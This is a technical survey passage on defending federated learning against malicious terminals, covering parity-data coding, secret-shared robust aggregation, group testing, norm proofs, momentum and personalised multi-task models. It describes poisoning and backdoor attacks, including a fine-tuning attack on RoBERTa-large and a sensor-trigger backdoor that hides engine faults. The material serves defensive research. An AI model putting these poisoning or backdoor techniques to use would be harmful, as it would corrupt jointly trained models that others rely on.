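### Sending encoded data in advance

Terminals can share a disguised version of their data instead of the raw data. Dhakal, Prakash and colleagues developed the first such scheme, for linear regression with slow terminals, in *Coded Federated Learning* (2020).

1. Before training, each terminal forms many random mixtures of its samples, such as 0.4x₁ − 1.2x₂ + 0.7x₃, and keeps the weights secret.
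2. It sends these mixtures, called parity data, to the server once. The server adds up the parity data from all terminals.
3. In each round, the server waits for a fixed time, computes a gradient from the parity data itself, and adds it to the gradients that have arrived.

The random weights largely cancel when there are many mixtures, so the gradient of the parity data approximates that of the raw data. Each terminal also scales its samples according to how likely it is to be late, so that on average the server's own gradient makes up for any terminal gradients that are missing.

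Dhakal and colleagues simulated 24 terminals with 300 samples each and a model with 500 parameters. In one setting, coding made training 2.5 times as fast, but the terminals transmitted 1.8 times as much data.

They state that nobody can decode the raw data from the parity data, but leave a formal analysis of privacy to later work. The parity data reveal more than that statement suggests. In the setting above, each terminal sent 1,152 mixtures of only 300 samples. The cancellation that makes the gradient accurate also lets the server estimate how the features of one terminal's data correlate. And because 300 samples span only part of a 500-dimensional space, the mixtures reveal exactly which part. A server that already had somebody's record could check whether it lies in that part, and so tell almost with certainty whether the terminal had used it. *Coding for Straggler Mitigation in Federated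 Learning* (2021) also objects that parity data give less privacy than ordinary federated learning.

In *Adaptive Coded Federated Learning* (2024), terminals reduce the leak by adding random noise to their coded data before uploading them, and the server varies the weight it gives to the resulting gradient during training. Adding more noise reduces the leak further but makes the gradient less accurate.

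Another remedy is a one-time pad, a random key that a terminal adds to its data. *CodedPaddedFL and CodedSecAgg* (2021) uses it to make gradient codes possible without showing anyone the raw data. Suppose a terminal holds the number 7, adds the key 12 and gives the result, 19, to a neighbour. The neighbour multiplies 19 by the current parameter, 3, and sends 57 to the server. The server knows the key but not the padded number, so it subtracts 12 × 3 and gets 21, which is 7 × 3. The neighbour never learns the 7. If the server and the neighbour cooperate, though, they can recover it at once. (A variant, *Computational Code-Based Privacy in Coded Federated Learning* (2022), protects the data only against terminals with limited computing power.)

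All these schemes deal with slow terminals, not malicious ones. In Dhakal and colleagues' method, the server adds up the parity data without checking them, so a single malicious upload before training would distort every later round. Padding is more promising because it lets several terminals process the same block, so the server can compare their results. With 2s + 1 copies, a code like DRACO's could in principle correct false computations. It could not detect poisoned data, which padding makes harder to find because padded records look equally random whether they are true or false.

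### Robust rules on secret shares

Terminals can use secret sharing to hide their gradients instead of their data and still let the server apply a robust rule. To share the number 5, a terminal picks a random slope, say 3, and gives three other terminals one value each of 5 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and its value at zero, which is the secret, but no one can learn anything about the secret from a single share. (Real systems calculate modulo a large prime, as in Lagrange coded computing.) The sum of two terminals' shares is also a share of the sum of their secrets.

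*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) uses shares to run nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum or MultiKrum. A round has five steps.

1. Each terminal rounds its gradient to whole numbers and sends a share to every other terminal. A verification step detects inconsistent shares.
2. The terminals use their shares to calculate shares of the distance between every two gradients. The server decodes the distances and corrects false answers, as with a Reed–Solomon code.
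3. The server chooses the nearest neighbours of each gradient and retrieves their sum. It uses private information retrieval, a way of requesting data without revealing which items one wants, so the terminals don't learn who the neighbours are. They add a common random mask, so the server can't read the sum.
4. The server sends shares of the masked sums back. The terminals remove the mask and calculate the distances between the mixtures.
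5. The server applies its rule to those distances and decodes only the result.

With Krum, the mixing gives the same coefficient as Allouah and colleagues' open version. Up to z curious terminals can pool what they see without learning another terminal's gradient, provided N is greater than both 3s and 2(z + s). With N = 40 terminals, of which s = 10 are malicious, z can be at most nine.

The server learns all the distances between gradients, which determine their relative positions except for rotation and reflection. It could infer, for example, which hospitals have similar patients. Egger and Bitar also assume that no terminal cooperates with the server, but a single malicious terminal could reveal the common mask, allowing the server to read sums of other terminals' gradients.

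Traffic is very high because each terminal transmits on the order of N² gradients per round, mostly to verify the shares. In the earlier example with 100 terminals and a million parameters, that is 10,000 × 4 MB, or 40 GB per terminal, instead of 4 MB. BREA and ByzSecAgg, two older schemes that apply MultiKrum to shares without mixing, need on the order of N gradients or fewer.

Egger and Bitar make up for this by shortening the gradients before sharing them. In zero-order estimation, a terminal shifts the model slightly in a random direction, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and measures the difference in error. This gives the slope in that direction, a single number, without computing the full gradient. All terminals use the same directions, so they need to send only the slopes. This is precoding in the strict sense, and because it is linear apart from a small approximation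 error, terminals with the same gradient still send almost the same message.

They trained a classifier with 7,840 parameters on handwritten digits, using 40 terminals, ten of them malicious, and very uneven data. The table shows the highest accuracy during training, in per cent, averaged over five runs. In the "reversed average" attack, the malicious terminals send the average of the honest updates with its sign reversed, scaled to do the most damage.

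| Attack | MultiKrum | With mixing | With mixing, 64 slopes instead of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little is enough | 86.1 | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| Reversed average | 45.5 | 60.0 | 54.9 |
| Reversed signs | 52.8 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| False labels | 87.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |

Sending 64 numbers instead of 7,840 did little harm. Accuracy of about 60 per cent on digits is still poor, and a server under attack could not identify the round at which to stop for the best model.

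The saving is far greater when fine-tuning a large pretrained model. Egger and Bitar fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 15 terminals that shared five slopes per round. By their communication formula, ignoring constants, each terminal would transmit about 27 million numbers over all 20,000 rounds, less than a tenth of the size of one ordinary gradient. Three terminals used the "a little is enough" attack, and the private rules did about as well as a trimmed mean with access to every message.

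### Testing the sums of overlapping groups

Secure aggregation is a simpler and more common way to hide updates. In one version, each pair of terminals agrees on a random mask. One terminal adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel and the server learns only the sum. A server that sees only one sum can't tell which terminal sent a malicious update, and the same is true when gradients add up over a radio channel.

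*FedGT* adapts a method from medical laboratories, which mix several blood samples and test the mixture. The server puts the terminals into overlapping groups and securely obtains the sum of each group's updates. It tests each group's resulting model on a small set of clean data, then works out which terminals best explain the bad results. Suppose terminals 1, 2 and 4 form one group and terminals 2, 3 and 5 form another. If both groups fail and only one terminal is malicious, it must be terminal 2.

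Overlapping groups can expose individual updates. If one group contains terminals 1, 2 and 3 and another contains terminals 1 to 4, the server can subtract the first group's sum from the second's to get terminal 4's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that privacy depends on the smallest number of terminals that can remain when the server adds or subtracts sums. They choose the groups from tables of error-correcting codes to keep this number high. Their main design has 15 terminals in eight overlapping groups of four. Every combination of sums involves at least four terminals, so the design is as private as secure aggregation among four.

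The server tests the groups in only one round, which roughly doubles that round's traffic. In the test with relabelled horses, *FedGT* reduced the share of horses that the model mistook for deer from nearly 40 per cent to 5.3 per cent, compared with 25.2 per cent for a securely computed geometric median. *FedGT* can thus detect poisoned data that a gradient code would include.

The method does not withstand Byzantine terminals, which could send a good update in the test round and attack in the next. Xhemrishi and colleagues assume instead that attackers poison their data before training and cannot change their behaviour later, an assumption they consider realistic for a group of banks or hospitals. The method also fails if every group contains a malicious terminal. For five malicious terminals among the 15, they chose the groups to keep the probability of this below 20 per cent. The exact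 decoder's computation grows exponentially with the number of groups, so it is impractical for thousands of phones.

Here too, a defence can mistake unusual terminals for malicious ones. On images of skin lesions from different clinics, *FedGT* sometimes excluded honest terminals whose data differed strongly from the rest. Excluding them improved overall accuracy in several tests, but the common model then learned nothing from those terminals' patients.

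### Proving that an update is short

A terminal can also attach a cryptographic proof that the length of its hidden update is within a fixed limit. With a zero-knowledge proof, the server can verify this without learning anything else about the update. The server rejects updates without a valid proof and adds up the others without seeing them. It can thus enforce the limit, whereas the 2020 penalty method relied on terminals to respect its limit on length voluntarily.

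In this report's first example, four honest terminals had gradients of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.6. If gradient magnitude is limited to 2, the attacker can send nothing lower than −2, instead of −54.4. The average is then 0.48, and the model still moves in the right direction. If the honest gradients are scattered, at −1.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 6.1, the limit has to be at least 6.1 to accept all of them. An attacker can then send −6.1, which makes the average −0.34 and moves the model in the wrong direction.

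The proof guarantees only that an update's length is within the limit. An update just below the limit may still point in any direction, and s attackers can together add up to s times the limit to the sum. Terminals must also do extra work that grows with the number of parameters. Systems that already use secret shares can avoid such proofs, because the arithmetic that gives Egger and Bitar's server the distance between two gradients would also give it the length of one.

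The limit works better if terminals measure length from a public reference point, such as the previous round's result, instead of from zero. Each honest terminal shortens its own difference from that point if necessary and proves that it has done so. The sum of these differences is all the server needs for one step of centred clipping, the rule that reached 91.5 per cent under the mimic attack. (In that test the server read every message, so it measures the effect of the limit but not the cost of proofs.)

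Wang and colleagues prove that centred clipping leaves a lasting error when attackers pull in a common direction and the data vary. If a fifth of the terminals are malicious and all pull the same way, and no honest message lies too far out, the squared error is a third of the spread. No rule can have a smaller coefficient for this share of attackers, so clipping is a reasonable choice in the worst case. It does worse than necessary against crude attacks, because a far-off message still shifts the result by the most that clipping allows, while their own rule ignores such messages. Both results assume an ideal limit, which depends on a spread that the server doesn't know and can't easily estimate when updates are hidden.

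### Sending momentum instead of gradients

The cheapest encoding in this group uses no cryptography. Terminals usually compute each gradient from a small random batch of their data, so it varies from round to round. With terminal-side momentum, each terminal keeps a running average m and sends that instead of its latest gradient g:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

Averaging each terminal's gradients over time reduces the variance of an honest message to about a nineteenth, as long as the model barely changes. This leaves much less room for the "a little is enough" attack. The encoding adds no traffic, and each terminal stores only one more vector. However, terminals need to take part regularly, because a phone that returns after a long absence would send an average of outdated gradients.

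Momentum reduces random variation but not lasting differences between terminals. Suppose a terminal's full dataset gives a gradient of 6.1 and its batch gradients vary around that value with a standard deviation of 2. Momentum reduces the deviation to about 0.46, but the message stays near 6.1 even if the average over all terminals is 1.1. Karimireddy and colleagues found in experiments on sorted data that momentum alone was "not enough" against the strongest attacks and had to be combined with bucketing.

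Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) confirm this theoretically in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*. In their setup, terminals send momentum to a server, which applies a robust rule and then takes a step of fixed length. They prove that the expected length of the gradient falls to a floor of 4κβ, where κ is a version of the robustness coefficient that uses plain instead of squared distances. Batch noise contributes only to terms that vanish over time, but reducing those terms tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The floor disappears only if all honest terminals have the same gradients.

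Experiments by Allouah and colleagues in 2023 show that accuracy under attack depends heavily on how the server processes the momentum it receives. Seventeen terminals with very uneven data, four of them malicious, learned to recognise digits. The honest terminals sent momentum in every test. The table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, under the worst of five attacks. Without an attack, accuracy was 98 per cent.

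| Server's rule | Momentum only | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |

With Krum, momentum alone was no more accurate than guessing. Mixing improved the results of every rule by more than the theory can explain. Wang and colleagues note that the proof guarantees an improvement only when the malicious share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth, while the share in this test was almost a quarter. Even with the best combination, the attack reduced accuracy by 19 percentage points.

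## Protecting several related models at once

Dong and colleagues suggested precoding for multi-task learning rather than for training a single common model. A phone keyboard, for instance, could learn grammar from all users and vocabulary from its owner alone. Using personal models changes both what an attacker can target and what a gradient code would have to recover.

### Two ways to connect the models

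In the penalty form, each terminal k has a complete model θₖ, and training minimises

f₁(θ₁) + … + f_N(θ_N) + λ · (‖θ₁ − c‖ + … + ‖θ_N − c‖)

where fₖ(θₖ) is the model's error on terminal k's data and c is a common centre that training also adjusts. With λ = 0 every terminal learns alone, and a very large λ makes all the models identical. Some versions square the distances, and others compare neighbouring models directly instead of using a centre.

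In the shared-representation form, terminals share their first layers, and each keeps its own last layer, or head. The shared layers turn the raw input into a short list of features, called the representation, and the head turns those features into a prediction. In each round, a terminal first fits its head to its own data. It then uses that data to compute an update to the shared layers and sends only that update.

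Suppose two terminals predict a number from two unrelated inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answers are 2(x₁ + x₂) on one terminal and −(x₁ + x₂) on the other. No single linear model fits both, and the two terminals' gradients differ by 3 in each entry whatever the model's parameters are. If the terminals share a representation but have their own heads, training can settle on the feature x₁ + x₂, with heads of 2 and −1. Both models are then exact, so both gradients for the shared layers are zero.

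### What an attacker can reach

In the penalty form, the damage depends on whether the penalty squares the distances. Suppose a setting of 1.0 fits a terminal's own data best, and an attacker has moved the centre, c, from 1.1 to −10. If the terminal minimises ½(θ − 1.0)² + ½(θ − c)², it settles at −4.5, halfway between the two. With a squared penalty, an attacker with enough influence over the centre can therefore move every honest model to any setting.

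With the unsquared penalty λ|θ − c| and λ = 0.3, the same terminal ends up at 0.7. The penalty's pull is the same at any distance from the centre, so it cannot move the model more than λ from the terminal's own best setting. The terminal computes this step itself, so false messages cannot bypass the limit. But λ also limits what the terminal can learn from others. If its data are poor and its own setting is off by 2, honest neighbours can reduce that error by at most 0.3.

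A shared representation has no such limit. Each terminal keeps its own head, so an attacker can't alter it directly, but the head can use only the features that the shared layers supply. If the server averages updates, one attacker can replace the feature x₁ + x₂ with x₁ − x₂, which is uncorrelated with the answers on both terminals. Neither terminal can then do better than setting its head to zero, so the attacker ruins both tasks.

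### Coding each task's gradient

No published scheme appears to apply a gradient code to multi-task learning, and none of the multi-task defences described below has several terminals process the same data. The analysis below therefore extends the single-model theorems to several tasks. It applies where the designer is allowed to copy data, for example in a data centre that trains two models.

DRACO's bound of 2s + 1 copies holds for each task separately, because an attacker can falsify one task's gradient and report the others truthfully. Suppose there are five terminals, one of them malicious, and two tasks, A and B, with gradients of 2 and −1. Each task needs three terminals, so one has to work on both.

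| Terminal | Tasks | Separate messages | Mixed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | A and B | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| 4 | B | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | B | −1 | −1 |

With separate messages, the server takes one vote per task. Terminal 3 can send false messages for both tasks, but it is outvoted two to one each time. A terminal that works on T tasks has to upload T vectors this way, so terminal 3 uploads two.

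Terminal 3 could instead send the sum of its two gradients. If terminal 1 sends 50, its message doesn't match terminal 2's, so one of those two is malicious and the other three terminals are honest. Task B's gradient is therefore −1, and subtracting it from terminal 3's message gives 1 − (−1) = 2 for task A. If terminal 3 is malicious, the other four terminals' messages match in pairs and the server doesn't need terminal 3's. Five vectors therefore give the same protection as six, with no extra gradient computation.

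The saving grows with the number of tasks. Separate reports take T(2s + 1) vectors. With mixed messages, the server needs at least T + 2s, because even if any 2s are useless, the rest must determine all T gradients. For ten tasks and two attackers, the totals are 50 and 14. Each task still needs five copies, so mixing reduces only the traffic. Coding for a single model is easier because the server needs only the sum of the gradients.

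Now suppose that only terminal 5 holds the data for task B, so no other terminal can check its gradient for that task. This doesn't matter for the head, because terminal 5 is the only one that uses it and never has to send its gradient. The common layers, however, are still exposed to a malicious gradient from terminal 5. To check its gradient for those layers, another terminal would need both its data and its current head, since the gradient depends on both. Copying would therefore reveal more than it does in single-model training, and terminal 5 would have to send its head again every round because the head keeps changing.

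When data stay on the terminals, the server can only limit the damage to the common layers. Published methods do this by choosing which terminals to trust, limiting how strongly models affect one another, or applying a robust rule to the common layers.

### Testing neighbours' models on local data

An early method lets each terminal decide which other terminals to learn from. *Byzantine Resilient Distributed Multi-Task Learning* (Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos, 2021) considers networks without a server, in which terminals send their models to their neighbours. Each terminal takes a gradient step on its own data and then replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models.

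Older methods of this kind gave more weight to neighbours with similar models, usually in inverse proportion to the squared distance between the models. An attacker can exploit this by sending a model almost identical to the victim's. Suppose a terminal's model was 1.00 in the last round, and training on its own data now moves it to 1.05. Two honest neighbours send 1.10 and 0.80, and an attacker sends 0.99.

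| Model | Distance from 1.00 | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Own, 1.05 | 0.05 | 3.8% |
| Honest, 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| Honest, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.2% |
| Attacker, 0.99 | 0.01 | 95.0% |

The weighted average is 0.993. The terminal's model has moved backwards even though its own data and one of its neighbours pointed forwards. The attacker can repeat this attack every round.

Li and colleagues measure similarity by performance instead. Each terminal runs its neighbours' models on its own data, discards those that do worse than its own, and averages the rest with its own model, weighting each by one over its loss (its average error). If its own loss is 0.4 and three neighbours have losses of 0.2, 0.8 and 5, it keeps only its own model and the first neighbour's, with weights of one third and two thirds. When the loss is convex in the parameters, the averaged model's loss is never more than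 the weighted average of the individual losses, which here is 0.27. Cooperation can therefore never do worse than learning alone, even if all the neighbours are malicious.

This is an unusually strong guarantee, since robust aggregation rules fail once half the messages are false. The guarantee is possible because each terminal has its own data as a reference and needs a model only for those data. But the filter also rejects useful messages. If the best setting is 1.0 and two honest terminals have reached 0.9 and 1.2, the terminal at 0.9 rejects its neighbour's value, although their average of 1.05 would halve its error.

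The proof also assumes access to true losses, which a terminal with little data can only estimate. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex, although the method worked with one in the paper's tests. Loss-based weights beat distance-based weights, equal weights and learning alone in those tests, which covered locating targets, recognising activities from phone sensors and classifying digits. The attackers only sent random numbers, so the tests provide little evidence about cleverer attacks. A model with a backdoor, for example, would pass the loss test and receive a high weight.

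### What penalties cost in large models

The unsquared penalty limits an attacker's reach to λ, but a more precise question is how accurate the personal models can be under attack. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, answer it for N tasks with n samples each and d parameters per model. Attackers control all the data of s tasks. The paper proves that no method can guarantee every honest terminal k an error below the order of

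min { √(d/(nN)) + β√(s/N) + βₖ + (s/N)/√n , √(d/n) }

where βₖ is how far terminal k's gradient may differ from the average gradient, and β² bounds the average of the squared differences, as before.

The last expression, √(d/n), is the error of learning alone, and the sum before it is the error of cooperating. The sum's first term comes from having a finite amount of data in total, its third from applying other people's data to a different task, and the other two from the attackers. Squaring β√(s/N) gives (s/N)β², the same limit as for a single model, but a personal model can instead be trained on local data alone.

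Suppose 10,000 terminals have 1,000 samples each, 1,000 of the terminals are malicious, and the models have 100 parameters. Leaving out constants, a terminal that learns alone has an error of 0.316. If all the honest tasks are identical, cooperation could reduce the error to 0.006. If β and βₖ are both 0.1, cooperation could reduce it to 0.14, and once they exceed about 0.24, cooperation no longer reduces the error.

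Penalty methods don't reach this limit. Tian and colleagues prove that for a broad class of penalties around a common centre, the attackers' contribution can be of order (s/N)√(d/n), which is √d times the (s/N)/√n in the lower limit. For identical tasks in the example, the total error becomes 0.035 instead of 0.006. The extra error matters less when the tasks differ, adding only about a fifth when β and βₖ are 0.1. It is also noticeable only with a very large number of terminals, because with 100, the shortage of data alone would cause an error of 0.03.

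The factor √d arises because the method for finding a common centre accounts for how far away each model is, but not for whether many models are off in the same direction. In the example, an honest terminal's own estimate is typically 0.316 from the truth, but this error is spread over 100 dimensions, so the estimate varies by only 0.032 in any one direction. Attackers can place all their models 0.316 from the truth in the same direction. Each is then no farther away than a typical honest estimate, but together they shift the centre in that direction. Tian and colleagues argue that the geometric and coordinate-wise medians have the same weakness.

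Their own method looks for such directions. The server finds the direction in which the terminals' gradients vary most beyond what it expects from honest data. If the excess is too large, it randomly removes one of the terminals farthest out in that direction, with the most extreme being the most likely to be removed, and repeats the test. In the example, attackers would stand out by ten standard deviations. The server then averages the remaining gradients, and each terminal combines that average with its own gradient, keeping the result within a fixed distance λ of its own gradient. The error matches the lower limit, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as each terminal has at least about as many samples as the model has parameters.

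The table gives the honest terminals' average error in a simulated linear regression with 40 tasks, eight of them contaminated. Each task has 50 samples and 50 parameters.

| Method | Identical tasks | Moderately different | Very different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 1.87 | 1.90 | 2.04 |
| Plain average, one model | 13.06 | 13.12 | 13.35 |
| Coordinate-wise median, one model | 0.41 | 1.44 | 3.21 |
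| Unsquared penalty, personal models | 0.39 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Filtering, personal models | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.62 |

When the tasks were very different, the common model protected by the median performed worse than models the terminals could have learned alone. Both personal methods still performed better than learning alone. However, the contaminated data followed a fixed pattern that was not designed to evade the filter.

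The penalty method did much worse on real phone-sensor data from 30 people, where the task was to tell sitting from other activities. With a tenth of the people's data contaminated, it was wrong 15.4 per cent of the time, compared with 5.8 per cent for learning alone and 2.2 per cent for filtering. A limit of λ evidently helps little when λ is large.

The filtering method would require a lot of computation and communication in a federated system because it compares all terminals' gradients at the common model and again at each personal model. With 100 terminals and a million parameters, each terminal would have to compute gradients at 101 models per round and upload 404 MB instead of 4 MB. Terminals would also see each other's personal models. The paper studies contaminated data, but the same algorithm can be used against Byzantine terminals, which send false messages, because it filters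 gradients.

### Robust rules for the common layers

When the models share a representation, the server can apply any robust rule to the updates for the common layers. Le and Moothedath tested this with the geometric median and Krum. Malicious terminals added random noise to their common layers before sending them. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer. The "guessing" column assumes that a terminal's classes are equally common.

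| Data | Terminals (malicious) | Classes per terminal | Guessing | No attack | Average | Geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 (20) | 2 | 50 | 87.7 | 52.1 | 72.9 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 (20) | 5 | 20 | 80.2 | 32.7 | 58.6 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (100) | 2 | 50 | 80.8 | 58.2 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
| FEMNIST | 150 (50) | 3 | 33 | 76.6 | 35.3 | 55.3 | 54.1 |

The 52.1 per cent accuracy under plain averaging is barely better than guessing, because each terminal had only two classes to choose between, so it is little evidence that personal heads give partial protection. Robust rules recovered much of the loss, though with five classes per terminal, accuracy stayed 18 points below the level without an attack. Random noise is also among the easiest attacks to filter out.

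The FEMNIST test had an additional problem because only 30 terminals, a fifth of the total, were drawn at random in each round, and a third of all terminals were malicious. At least half of those drawn would be malicious in about five of the 200 rounds, and no robust rule can be relied on in those rounds.

Le and Moothedath also tested new terminals that joined after training and fitted only a head to the finished common layers. These terminals did better with layers trained under a robust rule than with layers trained by plain averaging under attack. Terminals that join later therefore benefit from the protection, but any damage to the common layers would also affect them, even if no attacker remains.

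Personal heads can also make a robust rule more accurate by reducing the spread of the honest messages. In the earlier example, the two gradients stayed 3 apart in each entry under one common model, but both reached zero with a shared representation. Toso and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their method, the terminals send momentum for the common layers, and the server applies a robust rule with coefficient κ. Sending momentum is precoding in the broad sense, but it is not a gradient code.

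The bound for several related models has no term like the lasting error of 4κβ² in the single-model guarantee. The error that remains after many rounds shrinks as terminals use more samples, even though the tasks differ.

The theorem assumes that one representation suits every honest terminal, so that a linear head on top of it explains that terminal's data apart from noise. It also assumes that training starts close to that representation, that κ is small, and that each terminal fits its head exactly. The error bound includes a term of order κσ²p/n, where σ² is the noise in the labels, p is the number of parameters in the common layers and n is the number of samples a terminal uses. With a million common parameters and 1,000 samples, this term is 1,000κσ². The theorem therefore explains why personal heads help, but its bound is too loose to be useful for a large network.

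Toso and colleagues ran experiments with 50 honest and five malicious terminals in each round, using nearest-neighbour mixing at the server. Against the mimic attack, in which attackers copy an honest terminal's message, Krum reached 88.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 with personal heads and 46.4 per cent with one common model. Most of that gap probably comes from how the data were split rather than from the attack, because each terminal had two of the ten classes and a head fitted to those two has a much easier task. In Le and Moothedath's tests, the gap was 48 points with no attackers.

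The test on school exams avoids this problem because the task is to predict a score rather than choose between classes. Each of 139 schools was a terminal, and each round included 20 honest terminals and five malicious ones. The table gives the mean squared error with Krum.

| Attack | One common model | Personal heads |
|---|---|---|
| A little is enough | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| Mimic | 0.653 | 0.630 |

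Predicting each school's average score for all its pupils gave an error of 0.883. Personal heads reduced the error by 17 per cent under one attack and by 4 per cent under the other, which made it almost the same under both. This is better evidence of robustness than the image results, though the gain is much smaller.

A robust rule can also defeat the purpose of personal models if it treats unusual terminals as attackers. *BR-MTFL*, by You, Yang and colleagues, describes a system for diagnosing motor faults in high-speed trains, with nine terminals that see different faults in different regions. The server groups the terminals' common layers by similarity and leaves out very small groups. The paper counts honest terminals with unusual data among the threats, because their updates can pull the common layers away from the faults that most terminals see. A terminal with a rare fault keeps its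 own classifier, but the server may leave its update out of the common layers that supply the classifier's features. Those features would then be least useful to the terminals with the most unusual faults.

### A backdoor through the common layers

Accuracy on ordinary data does not reveal every attack. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, simulated four airlines that jointly train a model to predict how long an engine will last and whether it is close to a fault. One malicious airline inserts an unusually low temperature reading into the training data for some of its engines and labels those engines healthy, so the model learns to overlook failing engines whenever that reading appears.

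With plain averaging and one common model, the attack hid 94.9 per cent of the faults it targeted. The error on normal data was 16.9 flight cycles, compared with 16.6 without an attack, a difference well within the variation between runs. A server that monitored only ordinary accuracy would therefore not have detected the attack, and neither would a terminal that tested its neighbours' models on its own data.

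The study then gave each airline its own head and averaged only the shared layers. The next table shows the attack's success rate (%) in the original test, with six airlines, and with four airlines whose engines fly under more varied conditions.

| Defence | Four airlines | Six airlines | Varied conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one common model | 94.9 | 45.8 | 99.9 |
| Personal heads only | 63.3 | – | – |
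| Krum, one common model | 6.4 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Krum on common layers, personal heads | 2.8 | 4.2 | 14.7 |

Personal heads did not protect the honest airlines. The backdoor's success rate on their models was 63.3 per cent, about the same as the 61.6 per cent on the malicious airline's own model, and ranged from 14 to 100 per cent over five runs. The low values came mostly from runs in which the researchers kept a model from an early round, before the backdoor had taken hold. Personal heads fail here because the attack makes the common layers learn to give a failing engine the same features as a healthy one, and an honest airline's head then correctly classifies those features as healthy.

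Krum provided the protection, and adding personal heads to it made no consistent difference to the attack's success. The heads are meant to improve accuracy, and without an attack they reduced the error to 15.0 cycles, compared with 17.9 for airlines that trained alone. Mitra and colleagues compare the 15.0 with 17.95 for plain averaging, but the latter figure comes from a single run. In the security tests, plain averaging had a mean error of 16.6 over five runs, so the heads' advantage over it may be only about half as large as that comparison suggests.

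Krum keeps one airline's update per round and discards the rest, which gives up part of the benefit of cooperation. With one common model and no attackers, it raised the error from 16.6 to 18.7 cycles, which is higher than the error from training alone. According to the study, combining Krum with personal heads reduces accuracy slightly, and the combination would probably not withstand an attacker who poisons only a few critical layers. Other researchers have used this method to get past MultiKrum.

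### How much to cooperate

A terminal with a personal model can also defend itself by learning less from others. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, analyse methods that interpolate between local learning and full cooperation. They work out how much a terminal should reduce cooperation, given how much the terminals' data differ and what share of attackers the system must tolerate. They also identify conditions under which full cooperation is strictly worse than the right mixture, and support the analysis with experiments on mean estimation and two-class image classification.

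A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a terminal's own model has an expected squared error of 1 and the common model has an expected squared error of C on this terminal's task. C includes both the honest differences between tasks and the damage done by attackers. The terminal gives a weight of α to the common model and 1 − α to its own. If the two errors are unrelated and its own error averages zero, the mixture has an expected squared error of

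(1 − α)² + α²C

which is smallest at α = 1/(1 + C). The next table compares the best weight with a fixed weight of 0.8.

| C | Best α | Error with best α | Error with α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.80 |

Suppose C is 0.25 without an attack. Cooperation with α at 0.8 then cuts the terminal's error by 80 per cent. If attackers raise C to 9, a terminal that keeps α at 0.8 has almost six times the error it would have alone. Lowering α to 0.1 keeps the terminal safe, but cooperation then cuts its error by only 10 per cent, so the attackers have still taken away most of what it could have gained from the other terminals.

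To choose α well, the terminal needs an estimate of C, which it can get by testing the common model on held-out data, though this test would not reveal a backdoor. Terminals with very little data could gain the most from a large α but are also the least able to tell whether the common model is good enough to justify it.
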